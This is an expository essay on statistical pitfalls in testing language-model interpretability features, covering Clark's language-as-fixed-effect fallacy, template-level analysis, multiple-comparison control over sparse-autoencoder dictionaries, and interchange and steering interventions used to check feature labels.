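In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised his colleagues' usual practice of checking that an effect held across participants and then stating it as a fact about the language. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from a 1964 paper by Coleman. Suppose people do some task, such as typing, equally well with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter draws a few nouns and verbs at random, happens to get nouns that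 are easy to type, and finds a highly significant advantage for nouns. Another draws different words, happens to get easy verbs, and finds the opposite with equal confidence.

Each result is correct for the words in that experiment, and adding participants only makes each experimenter more certain about those words. The same happens with real data. Liben-Nowell and colleagues could find matched sets of words that showed a large effect in either direction. To support a claim about nouns in general, the analysis has to treat the words as a sample, as it already treats the participants. Words are a random effect if a repeat of the experiment would draw new ones, and a fixed effect if every repeat would use the same ones.

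### F₁, F₂ and min F′

Experimenters in Clark's day tested effects with F ratios, which divide the variation between conditions by the variation to expect if the conditions made no difference. They could calculate the ratio in two ways. For F₁ they averaged over items and asked whether the effect was large compared with its variation from participant to participant. For F₂ they averaged over participants and compared the effect with the variation between items. When each word appears in only one condition, the formulas are

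F₁ = MS(treatment) / MS(treatment × participants)

F₂ = MS(treatment) / MS(items)

MS stands for mean square, a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. A large F₁ suggests that the difference would recur with new participants and the same words, and a large F₂ suggests that it would recur with the same participants and new words.

F₁ and F₂ can both be large when the treatment does nothing, so two significant ratios do not establish that a result is general, although many psychologists came to accept them as sufficient. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) explains why. The numerator grows if the treatment has an effect, but also if participants differ in how they respond to it or if the words differ in difficulty. The denominator of F₁ allows only for the participants, and that of F₂ only for the words.

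Clark proposed a ratio called F′ that allows for both at once, and a lower bound for it that anyone can calculate from the two familiar ratios:

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

Min F′ has (F₁ + F₂)² / (F₁²/n₂ + F₂²/n₁) denominator degrees of freedom, where n₁ and n₂ are the error degrees of freedom of F₁ and F₂. Suppose F₁ is 5.0 and F₂ is 4.5, each with 1 and 23 degrees of freedom. Both exceed 4.28, the threshold for p < 0.05, but min F′ is 22.5/9.5 = 2.4 with 1 and 46 degrees of freedom, so p is about 0.13. Schuurman (2011), in a seminar presentation, describes an example from a study of how earlier sentences influence judgements of grammaticality. One effect was significant by participants and marginal by items, but its p value by min F′ was 0.195.

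Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. In extreme cases, using F₁ or F₂ alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which for a test at the 5% level would be at least half of all experiments. Requiring both ratios to be significant still produced too many false positives. Min F′ stayed close to F′, but both were very conservative when items differed little or when participants responded alike to the treatment, so they would miss some real effects.

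### When matching and counterbalancing are enough

Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, replied that a separate item analysis is often unnecessary because the design already controls for items. In a counterbalanced experiment, every item appears in every condition. For example, half the participants read a sentence with a comma and half read it without one, and the two groups swap for the next sentence. A sentence that is slow to read then slows both conditions equally. Matching controls for items less completely, because it only makes it less likely that one set is easier by accident. Schuurman summarises this side of the debate as holding that F₁ is sufficient after careful matching or counterbalancing, that min F′ is necessary otherwise, and that requiring both F₁ and F₂ is always unfounded.

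The reply holds if items differ only in their overall level, or if the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about those items alone, but it doesn't extend to new items when the size of the effect varies between items. Suppose a comma helps readers a lot in some sentences and hinders them in others, and its average effect across the language is zero. A sample of twelve sentences may contain mostly ones where the comma helps, and counterbalancing cannot correct this.

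Barr and colleagues simulated such experiments, with 24 participants, counterbalanced items and no average effect. Both participants and items varied in how they responded to the treatment. Tests at the 5% level gave these rates of false positives:

| Analysis | 12 items | 24 items |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ alone | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| F₁ and F₂ both significant | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| min F′ | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Mixed model, intercepts only | 44.0% | 49.8% |
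| Mixed model, intercepts and slopes | 5.9% | 5.6% |

In a mixed model, an intercept lets each item have its own overall level, and a slope lets it have its own effect size. Without slopes, the model treats every response as independent evidence about the average effect, although responses to the same sentence are all affected by that sentence's peculiarities. The model with only intercepts did worse than F₁, which ignores items. Such models were nevertheless common. Of 20 articles with mixed models that Barr and colleagues found in one journal, six specified only intercepts and another six did not describe this part of the model.

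The exact percentages depend on how much the simulated items and participants varied, and Barr and colleagues drew those amounts from wide ranges. F₁ would have a lower rate in a real experiment whose items all show nearly the same effect.

### The same fallacy in tests of language models

Ball and colleagues looked for Clark's fallacy in tests of GPT-4. They asked the model to count how often a word appears in a random list of two words, with 500 new lists for every condition. For lists of 20 words, they found:

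| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Count "mango" among "mango" and "peach", question before the list | 48.2% |
| The same, with "airedale" and "aspidistra" | 29.6% |
| The same, with "mango" as 70% of the list on average | 30.8% |
| "Mango" and "peach", question after the list | 76.2% |

The usual margin of error for the first figure is ±4.4 points. It includes variation from the random choice of lists but not from the choice of words or phrasing. Reporting that GPT-4 can count in lists of 20 words with 48% accuracy, give or take 4 points, would therefore repeat Clark's mistake. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin is only a lower bound.

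Current models may count much better than GPT-4 did, but the statistical problem remains. The experiment includes only two phrasings and two pairs of words, so it shows that these choices matter more clearly than it shows how much. Estimating the variation across phrasings would take a sample of phrasings. Many evaluations do not report even the simple margin. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating error bars, observes that most of the literature still presents scores without them.

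### One model and a sample of templates

A test of one feature in one model has no sample of participants, so F₁ has no counterpart and the items carry all the uncertainty. In a test built from templates, the item is the template with all its fillings and versions, because a researcher who repeated the test from scratch would write new templates. Without the terms for participants, the mixed model becomes

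y = b₀ + b₁x + u(item) + v(item)·x + e

Here y is the feature's activation on a text, and x is 1 if the text has the labelled property and 0 if it is the control. The other terms mean the following:

- b₀ is the average activation on controls.
- b₁ is the average rise in activation when the property is present. The label predicts that it is positive.
- u(item) is the difference between a template's own level on controls and b₀. A story about a theft might activate a "lying" feature slightly even if everyone in it tells the truth.
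- v(item) is the difference between the effect in one template and b₁. The feature might rise by 3 when a character lies about a key and not at all when a child lies about homework.
- e is the variation that remains between fillings of the same template, for instance between stories about Anna and Ben and stories about other people.

A model adds no noise from trial to trial, so e comes entirely from the texts. More fillings average out e, but only more templates average out v(item).

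Subtracting the activation on each control from the activation on its partner gives

d = b₁ + v(item) + (e₁ − e₀)

The term u(item) has cancelled, as it does in a counterbalanced experiment. The term v(item) remains, so minimal pairs still need an analysis by item. In lme4, the statistical package that Barr and colleagues used, the formula for the full model is "activation ~ x + (1 + x | template)". Writing "(1 | template)" instead would leave out the slopes.

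A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models as well. Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, treat models as participants when they compare performance in English and Spanish. Their analysis of monolingual models covers six models from three architectures, which is a small sample by the standards of psychology. They also cite earlier work in which changing only the random training seed led to significant differences in performance.

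Each SAE training run produces a new dictionary, so feature 1729 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 1729 in another. The researcher needs a rule for finding a feature's counterpart, such as taking the feature whose activations correlate most strongly with the original's on ordinary text. The researcher should apply this rule before looking at the test items.

### What 1,000 pairs are worth

Suppose a researcher writes 40 templates and fills each one 25 times, which gives 1,000 pairs. A t-test that treats the 1,000 differences as independent gives t = 5.0, with a p value below one in a million. But differences from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, which means that v(item) accounts for 30% of their variance. The design effect measures how much this correlation inflates the variance of the average:

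design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2

Here m is the number of pairs per template and ρ is the correlation. The 1,000 pairs are equivalent to 1,000/8.2 ≈ 122 independent ones. The standard error is larger by a factor of √8.2 ≈ 2.86, so t falls to about 1.75. With 40 templates there are 39 degrees of freedom, and the p value is about 0.09.

The researcher can get the same result without estimating ρ, by averaging the 25 differences in each template and running an ordinary t-test on the 40 averages. If some templates have more fillings than others, the clustered standard error is more convenient. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version for paired differences, which simplifies to

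SE = (1/n) · √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ]

The inner sum adds the deviations from the overall average d̄ within template c, and n is the total number of pairs. If the pairs in a template all deviate in the same direction, their deviations accumulate before the sum is squared and the standard error grows, whereas the deviations of unrelated pairs largely cancel.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some benchmarks. Miller calculated simple and clustered standard errors for real models on three benchmarks. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the clustered error was 1.88 times the simple one. That corresponds to a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, where 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H. The correlation for a feature test could be anywhere in this range or above it, and the researcher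 has to estimate it from the differences.

### How many templates to write

With a correlation of 0.3, the same number of pairs can be worth very different amounts:

| Templates | Fillings of each | Pairs | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 122 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 133 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |

However many fillings a script generates, k templates give no more information than k/ρ independent pairs, which is 133 pairs for 40 templates. The first row matches a single type of contrast in BLiMP, the grammar benchmark. A test on that type may give a very precise result for its template, but one template is not enough to estimate how much the result would vary across other templates for the same contrast.

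The number of templates needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. In the example, the average difference was 0.16 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size in 80% of tests at the 5% level takes about 314 independent pairs. Using 103 templates with 25 fillings each, or 138 with five each, would also be enough. For an effect of half a standard deviation, about a dozen templates with 25 fillings each would be enough. A feature that is active on only a tenth of what its label covers may have a small average effect, which would take many templates to detect.

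Error bars are also less trustworthy when a test has few templates. Error bars based on the central limit theorem assume that averages follow a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points. For a test with templates, the relevant count is the number of templates. The t distribution corrects for uncertainty in the standard error, but still requires the template averages to be roughly normal.

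None of these calculations can compensate for a narrow choice of templates. Results from a hundred templates about lost property support conclusions only about similar stories.

### Features that are silent on most texts

The template averages for an SAE feature are often far from normally distributed. The feature is inactive in both versions of most templates and strongly active in a few, so the averages are mostly zeros with some large values. A permutation test doesn't assume a normal distribution. It assumes that if the property made no difference, the versions with and without it would be interchangeable. The researcher calculates the average difference for each template, randomly reverses the signs of some of these averages, and takes the overall mean. The researcher repeats the random reversal 10,000 times, and the p value is the share of the resulting means that are at least as far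 from zero as the real one. Reversing the signs of whole templates, never of single pairs, preserves the correlation between fillings of the same template.

This test also shows when the evidence comes from too few items. With k templates there are 2ᵏ ways of assigning the signs, so a two-sided p value cannot be lower than 2/2ᵏ. For five templates, that minimum is 0.0625. Templates in which the feature never activates do not lower this limit, because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing. If a feature is active in only four of 40 templates, the lowest possible p value is 0.125, however strongly it activates in those four.

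Average activations can also hide how a feature responds. Suppose two features both average 2.0 on angry texts and zero on calm ones. The first activates at 2.0 on every angry text, and the second activates at 20 on one angry text in ten. The label "anger" fits only the first. Researchers can tell the two apart by analysing how often a feature is active separately from how strongly it activates.

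Whether a feature is active is a yes-or-no outcome, and Baayen (2004), in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, argues that such outcomes call for logistic models instead of the ordinary analysis of variance:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a₀ + a₁x + u(item) + v(item)·x

Here p is the probability that the feature is active. Another model, fitted only to the texts that activate the feature, can then describe how strongly they activate it. Because this model leaves out the other texts, the texts it compares with and without the property may come from different templates and no longer form pairs.

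The logistic model fails when the feature is never active on a control, which is the result that best supports a label. The estimate of a₁ then grows without limit, and there are no control activations whose strength could be compared. In this case, the researcher can report the share of active texts for each template and run the permutation test on those shares.

### Choosing among thousands of features

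Researchers often search a whole dictionary for features that respond to a property. If an SAE has 16,384 features and none responds to the property, testing each one at the 1% level will still produce about 0.01 × 16,384 ≈ 164 false positives. Benito-Santos and colleagues point out that even six independent tests at the 5% level have about a 27% chance of producing at least one.

Holm's correction limits the probability of even one false positive. It compares the smallest of m p values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. With 16,384 features, the smallest p value has to be below about three in a million. A permutation test can reach that only if the feature responds in at least 20 templates.

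A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with knockoffs, artificial copies that preserve the correlations between features but carry no extra information about the outcome. Enkhbayar fitted a classifier to the features and their copies together, and selected a feature only if its weight exceeded its copy's by a sufficient margin. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and the candidates were the 512 most active of 32,768 features in an SAE for Pythia 70M. With a target rate of 10%, 129 features passed.

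The guarantee limits the average share of false selections to 10% over many repetitions of the procedure. The share in one selection can be higher, so the guarantee is weaker than Enkhbayar's interpretation that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false. It also requires an accurate model of how the features vary together. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, although one of the highest-ranked features is inactive on 95% of the sentences. A feature with a real but weak association can also fail to pass, so failure does not show that the remaining 383 features are noise, contrary to what the paper suggests.

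### One word behind 146 significant features

Correcting for the number of features does not help if each p value was calculated as if related texts were independent. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) give an unusually clear example of this problem, which they discovered themselves, in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, using 300 prompts of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A script produced the prompts by filling four templates with 29 names, eight places and eight objects. The model was right on 239 prompts and wrong on 61.

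They then compared the activations of 24,576 SAE features on failed and successful prompts. After Holm's correction, 146 features differed significantly. The strongest, feature 17,491, was about 56 times as active on average before a failure, with a standardised difference of 2.93 and a corrected p value below 10⁻¹⁰. Its labels on Neuronpedia refer to cryptographic keys.

The explanation was one of the eight objects, "the keys". John gave Mary the keys in 45 prompts, and the model failed on 42 of them, compared with 19 of the other 255. Feature 17,491 was almost inactive unless the prompt mentioned keys. It was responding to that word, which happened to appear in most of the prompts on which the model failed.

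The eight objects in this test are items too, like the templates. A permutation test by object would shuffle the feature's eight average activations among the objects. One shuffle in eight puts the high value on "the keys", so the p value is about 0.125. The earlier analysis counted the 45 prompts with keys as 45 separate pieces of evidence, although they were closer to one. A mixed model can include terms for both objects and templates, but eight objects are too few to estimate the variation between objects well.

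When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the prompts with keys, only five features passed Holm's correction. Part of that drop comes from the smaller sample, which had only 19 failures. The largest standardised difference also fell by about half, to 1.40, which a smaller sample alone would not explain.

### Testing on new items

A feature's measured effect is inflated on the items used to choose it, even after correction for multiple comparisons. If 16,384 independent features have no relation to a property, the largest effect among them will typically be about four standard errors above zero, but that feature's expected effect on new items is zero. The bias is smaller for a feature that is related to the property, but a feature chosen for its large effect has usually still had some luck on those items. Testing a feature therefore requires items that were not used to choose it.

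In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) chose candidate features on 7,063 prompts and made all their measurements on 1,755 others. This keeps chance quirks of the selection prompts from biasing the measurements. But both sets cover the same eleven tasks, so the split does not test whether a feature would behave the same way on a new task.

If a claim is meant to hold across templates, the prompts used to choose features and the prompts used to test them have to come from different templates. Otherwise, a feature that responds to a phrase in a shared template will pass the second test as easily as the first. A researcher with 100 templates might use 40 to choose features and reserve the other 60, with all their fillings, for the test. The words that fill the slots have to be split in the same way. If the researcher then tests ten candidates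 on the reserved templates, a correction for ten tests is enough, because the thousands of rejected features are not tested on those templates.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also repeated their search on five random samples of 300 prompts. In every sample, the model failed on at least 75% of the prompts with keys, but feature 17,491 came first in only one. The features that came first in the other four had all ranked among the top five in the original search. They may well respond to the same word, in which case small differences between samples determined which came first. All five samples used the same eight objects, so the repetition could confirm the effect of "keys" but could not show what would happen with other objects.

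### Adding items until the result is clear

With an ordinary significance test, adding templates until the result becomes significant raises the false positive rate. A researcher who checks the p value after every new template, and is willing to continue indefinitely, will eventually see it fall below 0.05 even if the feature has no relation to the property.

Sequential tests allow such checks. One kind resembles a series of bets against the hypothesis that the feature doesn't respond to the property. The researcher starts with a stake of 1. For every new template, the stake is multiplied by 1.5 if the feature is more active on the version with the property and by 0.5 if it is less active. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1 and the stake has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however long the researcher continues.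 Reaching 20 at any point is therefore significant at the 5% level. Thirty successes and ten failures would give

1.5³⁰ × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 187

Statisticians call the stake an e-value, and the sequence of stakes an e-process. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) applies the idea to whole sets of features. Each feature's e-process comes from pairs of runs, one with the feature's contribution to the model's activations intact and one with it removed (ablated). A procedure called e-BH then controls the false discovery rate at level α. It ranks K features from highest e-value to lowest and keeps the top k, for the largest k at which the kth e-value is at least K/(αk). This remains valid however the features depend on one another, which matters because many SAE features are active on the same texts.

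On artificial data with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs with a target of 5%. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, it kept six of 89 candidates. By the formula, each of the six must have had an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6) ≈ 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that directly fit the structure of the task. Knockoffs kept none on the same data, but they test whether a feature is associated with an outcome once the other features are known, whereas Khera tests whether removing the feature changes what the model does.

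*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals that also stay valid while an experiment is running. The method requires the researcher to state the distribution of inputs to which a result applies. In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2 Small, some apparent differences between interpretability methods lacked statistical support.

A betting test that lets a researcher stop at any time does not make related texts independent. If the researcher bets on every filling, 25 stories from a favourable template can multiply the stake by 1.5²⁵, or about 25,000, even though they all share one plot. The researcher therefore has to bet on templates. For a task like indirect object identification, where one noun changed the failure rate from 7.5% to 93.3%, the bets also have to cover new words for the slots.

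## Testing whether the model uses what the label names

A feature can pass every test on new words and new templates and still play no part in what the model writes. The label "lying" can involve three separate claims about a feature:

- The feature is active when a character lies.
- The model's output depends on the feature.
- The output depends on it in the way the label implies. If the feature's value falls, for instance, the model should treat the lie as an honest statement.

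Comparing a feature's activations on different texts shows only which texts activate it. To find out whether the model's output depends on the feature, a researcher has to change the feature's value partway through the computation and let the model finish.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

Let x be the activation vector at one token, d the feature's decoder direction and f its activation. The usual interventions each add some multiple of d to x:

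ablation: x′ = x − f · d

steering: x′ = x + c · d

interchange intervention: x′ = x + (f* − f) · d

Ablation removes the feature's contribution. Steering adds an amount c that the researcher chooses, usually at every token while the model writes. An interchange intervention uses two texts, a recipient and a donor. The model processes the recipient as usual, except that the feature takes its value from the donor, f*.

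Ablating a feature can cause damage unrelated to its label. In Delisle and Tan's study, the features whose removal did the most damage were often ones that help rebuild a few extremely large activation values. The rest of what these features add to the vector largely cancels out across the group, so removing one feature leaves some of the others' contributions uncancelled. In four models, removing only the part that other features normally cancel caused 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. A general loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a label, much weaker than damage limited to predictions that require the labelled property would be.

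Steering can push a feature to values it never takes on real text. An interchange intervention avoids this and also lets the researcher predict a specific result. If the label is right, the output should change to the one expected for the donor's feature value.

### Choosing the donors

A minimal pair supplies the recipient and the donor. In the story about the key, suppose the key is in Ben's pocket and Anna tells the guard "I have the key". The text ends with the question "Is Anna lying?", which the model should answer with "yes". The researcher copies feature A's value at the full stop inside the quotation, using the invented activations from the earlier table:

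| Text | Key with | Speaker | Status | Feature A | Predicted answer about Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, unedited | Ben | Anna | lie | 2.3 | yes |
| Recipient with the donor's value | Anna | Anna | truth | 0.3 | no |
| Recipient with the control's value | Anna | Ben | lie | 2.1 | yes |

The last two rows describe the texts that supply the values. The control differs from the recipient in more words than the donor does, but the control and the recipient both contain a lie, so copying the control's value should change nothing if the label is right. If the feature instead represents the location of the key, it would have the same value in the donor and the control, and copying from either would have the same effect.

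A feature could also pass by promoting the word "no" whenever its value is low. Half the recipients should therefore end with "Is Anna being honest?", so that the same edit has to change "no" to "yes". The researcher should also run the test in the other direction, copying from a lie into a truth.

### Testing neuron labels with interchange interventions

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions in the second half of their audit of GPT-4's neuron labels. In their example, the model processes "The year after 2023 is" with one neuron set to the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the neuron doesn't represent the year in a way that this task uses. The model must already solve the task perfectly, because otherwise a wrong answer could be the model's own mistake.

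The experiments themselves used other tasks and covered groups of neurons with similar labels, 80,000 neurons in all:

| Concept in the label | Example task |
|---|---|
| Numbers | converting 2 miles to kilometres |
| Verbs and time expressions | choosing "played" after "yesterday they also" |
| Locations | naming the capital of Canada |

For each task, the researchers ranked the neurons by the score of the relevant label and copied the values of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. They measured how often the output became the one expected from the donor. For comparison, they also chose neurons at random and by how well their activations matched the relevant words in the test texts.

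On most tasks, editing neurons with high-scoring labels worked about as well as editing random ones. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but much worse than ranking neurons by activation.

The ranking by activation shows that the test could detect useful neurons when the selection included them. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect of copying the whole layer. The comparison somewhat favours this ranking because, unlike the labels, it was based on the test texts. Huang and colleagues found no task in which copying a single neuron changed the output as expected. The result therefore counts against the labels as a guide to where a model uses a concept, but does not show that any particular neuron is unused.

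### Changing the subject or the distractor

Delisle and Tan built the control donor into a test of SAE features. They wrote 32,000 prompts from ten templates, 40 subject nouns and 20 distracting nouns, with each noun in the singular and the plural. In a prompt like "The key to the cabinet", the model should rank "is" above "are". The donor changes the number of the subject ("The keys to the cabinet"), so the correct verb becomes "are", while the control changes only the number of the distractor ("The key to the cabinets") and leaves the correct verb as "is". All versions have the same number of tokens, with matching words at the same positions.

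From the 50 features at the top of a ranking, the researchers picked five that best shifted the verb on one set of prompts. They tested these five on prompts with different templates and different words. An edit succeeded if copying from the donor changed the preferred verb and copying from the control did not. The original ranking went by ablation damage, and the corrected one left out the features that rebuild the extremely large values:

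| Model | Original ranking | Corrected ranking | Corrected, edit doubled | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 49.4% | 0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 72.9% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 78.7% | 0% |

Copying from the control left the verb unchanged on at least 98% of prompts. Copying one feature changed the verb nearly as often as copying five, for example 31.8% against 31.9% of the time on Pythia 1.4B. So a single SAE feature can sometimes carry enough information about grammatical number to change the verb, which no single neuron did in the audit of GPT-2 XL. But the rate varies between SAEs, from 3.3% to 17.6% across three training runs for GPT-2. The ten templates were also divided among five purposes, which left an average of two for the test, too few to estimate how the rate would vary across templates.

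The experiment compares rankings of features, but the same design would also work for a feature labelled "plural subject". A feature for plural nouns in general could pass too, though. Copying its activation from the donor makes the subject look plural, which changes the verb. Copying it from the control only makes the distractor look plural, which doesn't affect the verb if the model has learned English agreement. Checking whether the feature is active on plural distractors would separate the two labels, so tests on activations are still needed alongside the intervention.

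### New words and equal strength

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of sentence pair but controlled the nouns more carefully. For Gemma 2 9B, they divided 280 nouns into 70 blocks, each with two subjects and two distractors, and used no noun in more than one block. They treated the block as the unit of analysis, as a psycholinguist would treat an item. For Llama 3.1 8B, they chose twelve features on one set of sentences and tested them on word forms absent from that set. With the smaller of two SAEs, copying these features changed the preferred verb on 99 of 116 new inputs.

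These rates apply only to sentence pairs that the model answered correctly and whose activations the SAE rebuilt well enough to preserve the prediction. For Gemma 2 9B, these and other requirements left 252 of the 1,984 pairs.

The main question in the study was how to compare two edits of different strength. An SAE's encoder is only one way to assign activations to its features. Another is to take the features that the encoder found active and solve for the activations that rebuild the vector most accurately. The two methods give slightly different edits. One way to equalise them is to give both edits the same length as vectors. Another is to scale one edit until both change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

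KL = Σ p(w) · ln[p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability of token w before the edit and q(w) is its probability afterwards. On 304 new inputs for Llama, the encoder's edit changed the preferred verb 175 times. When the researchers matched the edits on length, the alternative edit produced 164 of those changes and one on another input. When they matched on KL instead, it gave the same result as the encoder's edit on every input.

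KL matching itself produces some of the agreement, because it scales the edits using the model's outputs on the same inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat KL matching as a way to diagnose differences between edits. For a test of a label, the result means that "a control edit of equal strength" is ambiguous until the researcher states which quantity is equal.

They also compared their agreement features in Gemma 2 9B with a random group of six features. They weakened the agreement edit until both groups had the same KL, which was possible on 25 of 34 inputs. The agreement features then shifted the scores of the two verbs towards the donor's answer by an average of 0.730, while the random group shifted them by 0.098. The agreement features therefore affected the verb more than their overall effect on the output would explain. But neither edit changed the preferred verb at this low strength,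 and there was only one random group.

### Random features and incoherent text

Random features are especially important when the outcome is free text that a judge has to classify. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* describes a search for features that make a model express particular emotions. For each candidate feature, the model wrote seven steered texts, and five language models each chose one of twelve emotions for every text. A feature qualified for an emotion if a majority of the judges chose that emotion for at least four of the seven texts and no other emotion for more than one text.

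Judges chose "confusion" for six of the seven texts steered with a random feature in Llama 3.1 8B, so by these criteria it would have qualified as a feature for confusion. The steering had made the text incoherent, and the judges, who had to pick an emotion, picked the one that incoherent text most resembles. An "incoherent" option would have helped, but the need for it was clear only from the random feature's results.

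The study now runs two random features in every such test. That is enough to expose a gross problem but not to measure how unusual a candidate is. If a labelled feature is compared with n random ones, and r of them have at least as large an effect, then

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

With two random features as controls, p cannot be lower than 1/3, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. The random features should come from the same SAE as the labelled one and be active about as often, and the edits should be equally strong by a stated measure. A researcher who intervenes on many labelled features also has to control false discoveries, as in any search through a dictionary.

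Random edits can damage the model's output, which is another reason to use many of them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3 1.7B with random directions about two-thirds as long as its average activation vector, and the variety of words in the output fell by about a third. A common automatic check for very short outputs and repeated words can miss this kind of damage. It flagged no failures in some steered texts whose word variety had fallen to about a third of normal.

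### What successful steering shows

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's main finding concerns labels that correctly describe when a feature is active but not what steering with it does. The top-activating examples of feature 3997 in Gemma 2 2B suggest disclaimers in which the model says it is an AI, along with comparisons to humans. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model three questions about its interests and collected 36 answers at each steering strength:

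| Steering | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers written as "we" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| c = −200 | 61.1% | 100% |

The label correctly predicts that steering against the feature reduces disclaimers, but not that the answers would use "we". The text remained coherent, with almost the same variety of words as before. Every answer used "we", including the 61% that still had a disclaimer, so "we" was not simply a replacement for missing disclaimers.

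A defender of the label could object that negative steering can push the feature below zero, where the encoder never puts it, and that a label based on real text doesn't cover such values. But in Qwen3 1.7B, positive steering of a feature with a similar label reduced disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4% when, based on the label, they should have risen. However, only 12 of these 96 texts were free of heavy repetition. The researchers tested 50 features in Qwen by a criterion they had fixed in advance and found no further coherent switch. They think the text broke down before other features could show one. There is therefore only one clean example, and it is unknown how common such features are.

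Other researchers have found much better agreement between steering and labels. In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and reported that SAE features did worse than simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the features had been poorly chosen and labelled. They took labels from the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and mainly on those posts. They then discarded features with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches.

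In AxBench, GPT-4o rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model cannot do well by repeating "baseball" in broken sentences. With their labels, the SAE features in Gemma 2 came close to LoRA, the benchmark's reference method, which trains a small set of additional weights. They scored lower than asking for the concept in the prompt.

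Jørgensen and Hansen's results are good evidence that some SAE features both respond to a topic and make the model write about it. They describe even the features chosen by the label-matching steps alone as "surprisingly causal of their identified labels". But they changed several things at once from Wu and colleagues' method. They selected features partly for their effect on outputs, and they tuned the steering strength for each feature instead of using one strength for all. Because their results come from carefully selected features, they don't show how far to trust the label of an arbitrary one.

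Topics are also an easy case, because a text that mentions baseball several times is about baseball. Suppose a feature labelled "anger" only promotes the word "furious". Steering makes the model write "furious", and the model then continues from that word into an angry paragraph, so a judge would confirm the label. Similarly, a feature labelled "deception" might make the model write about deception without making it deceive anyone. Steering with features that fail as detectors of reasoning can also still change a model's reasoning traces.

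To test more than the cue word, the outcome has to depend on the property without naming it. The recipient could be:

*His brother had emptied the college fund with his permission. When they next met, he gave his brother a*

The donor prompt contains "without his permission". If the model uses the feature to represent anger, copying the feature's value from the donor should make "shove" more likely relative to "hug". A feature that only promotes "furious" would not affect either word. To rule out a feature that promotes "shove" directly, the researcher can apply the same edit to the prompt "The next word on the list was", where anger should make no difference.

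### When an intervention changes nothing

Several features may contribute to the same prediction. Suppose the model's score for "is" exceeds its score for "are" by 5, and three features each contribute 2 to this margin. Ablating one leaves a margin of 3, so the model still prefers "is". Ablating all three lowers the margin to −1, so the model prefers "are". If the researcher ablates one feature at a time and records only the preferred verb, each feature looks irrelevant. Recording the margin would reveal all three contributions, unless the remaining features compensate for the ablated one.

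Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a possible case of such compensation in Qwen3 1.7B, with features labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". When they suppressed one feature at moderate strength, the model still wrote normal recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, some texts kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes instead of ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of about the same size and none of 360 for five other groups of three features.

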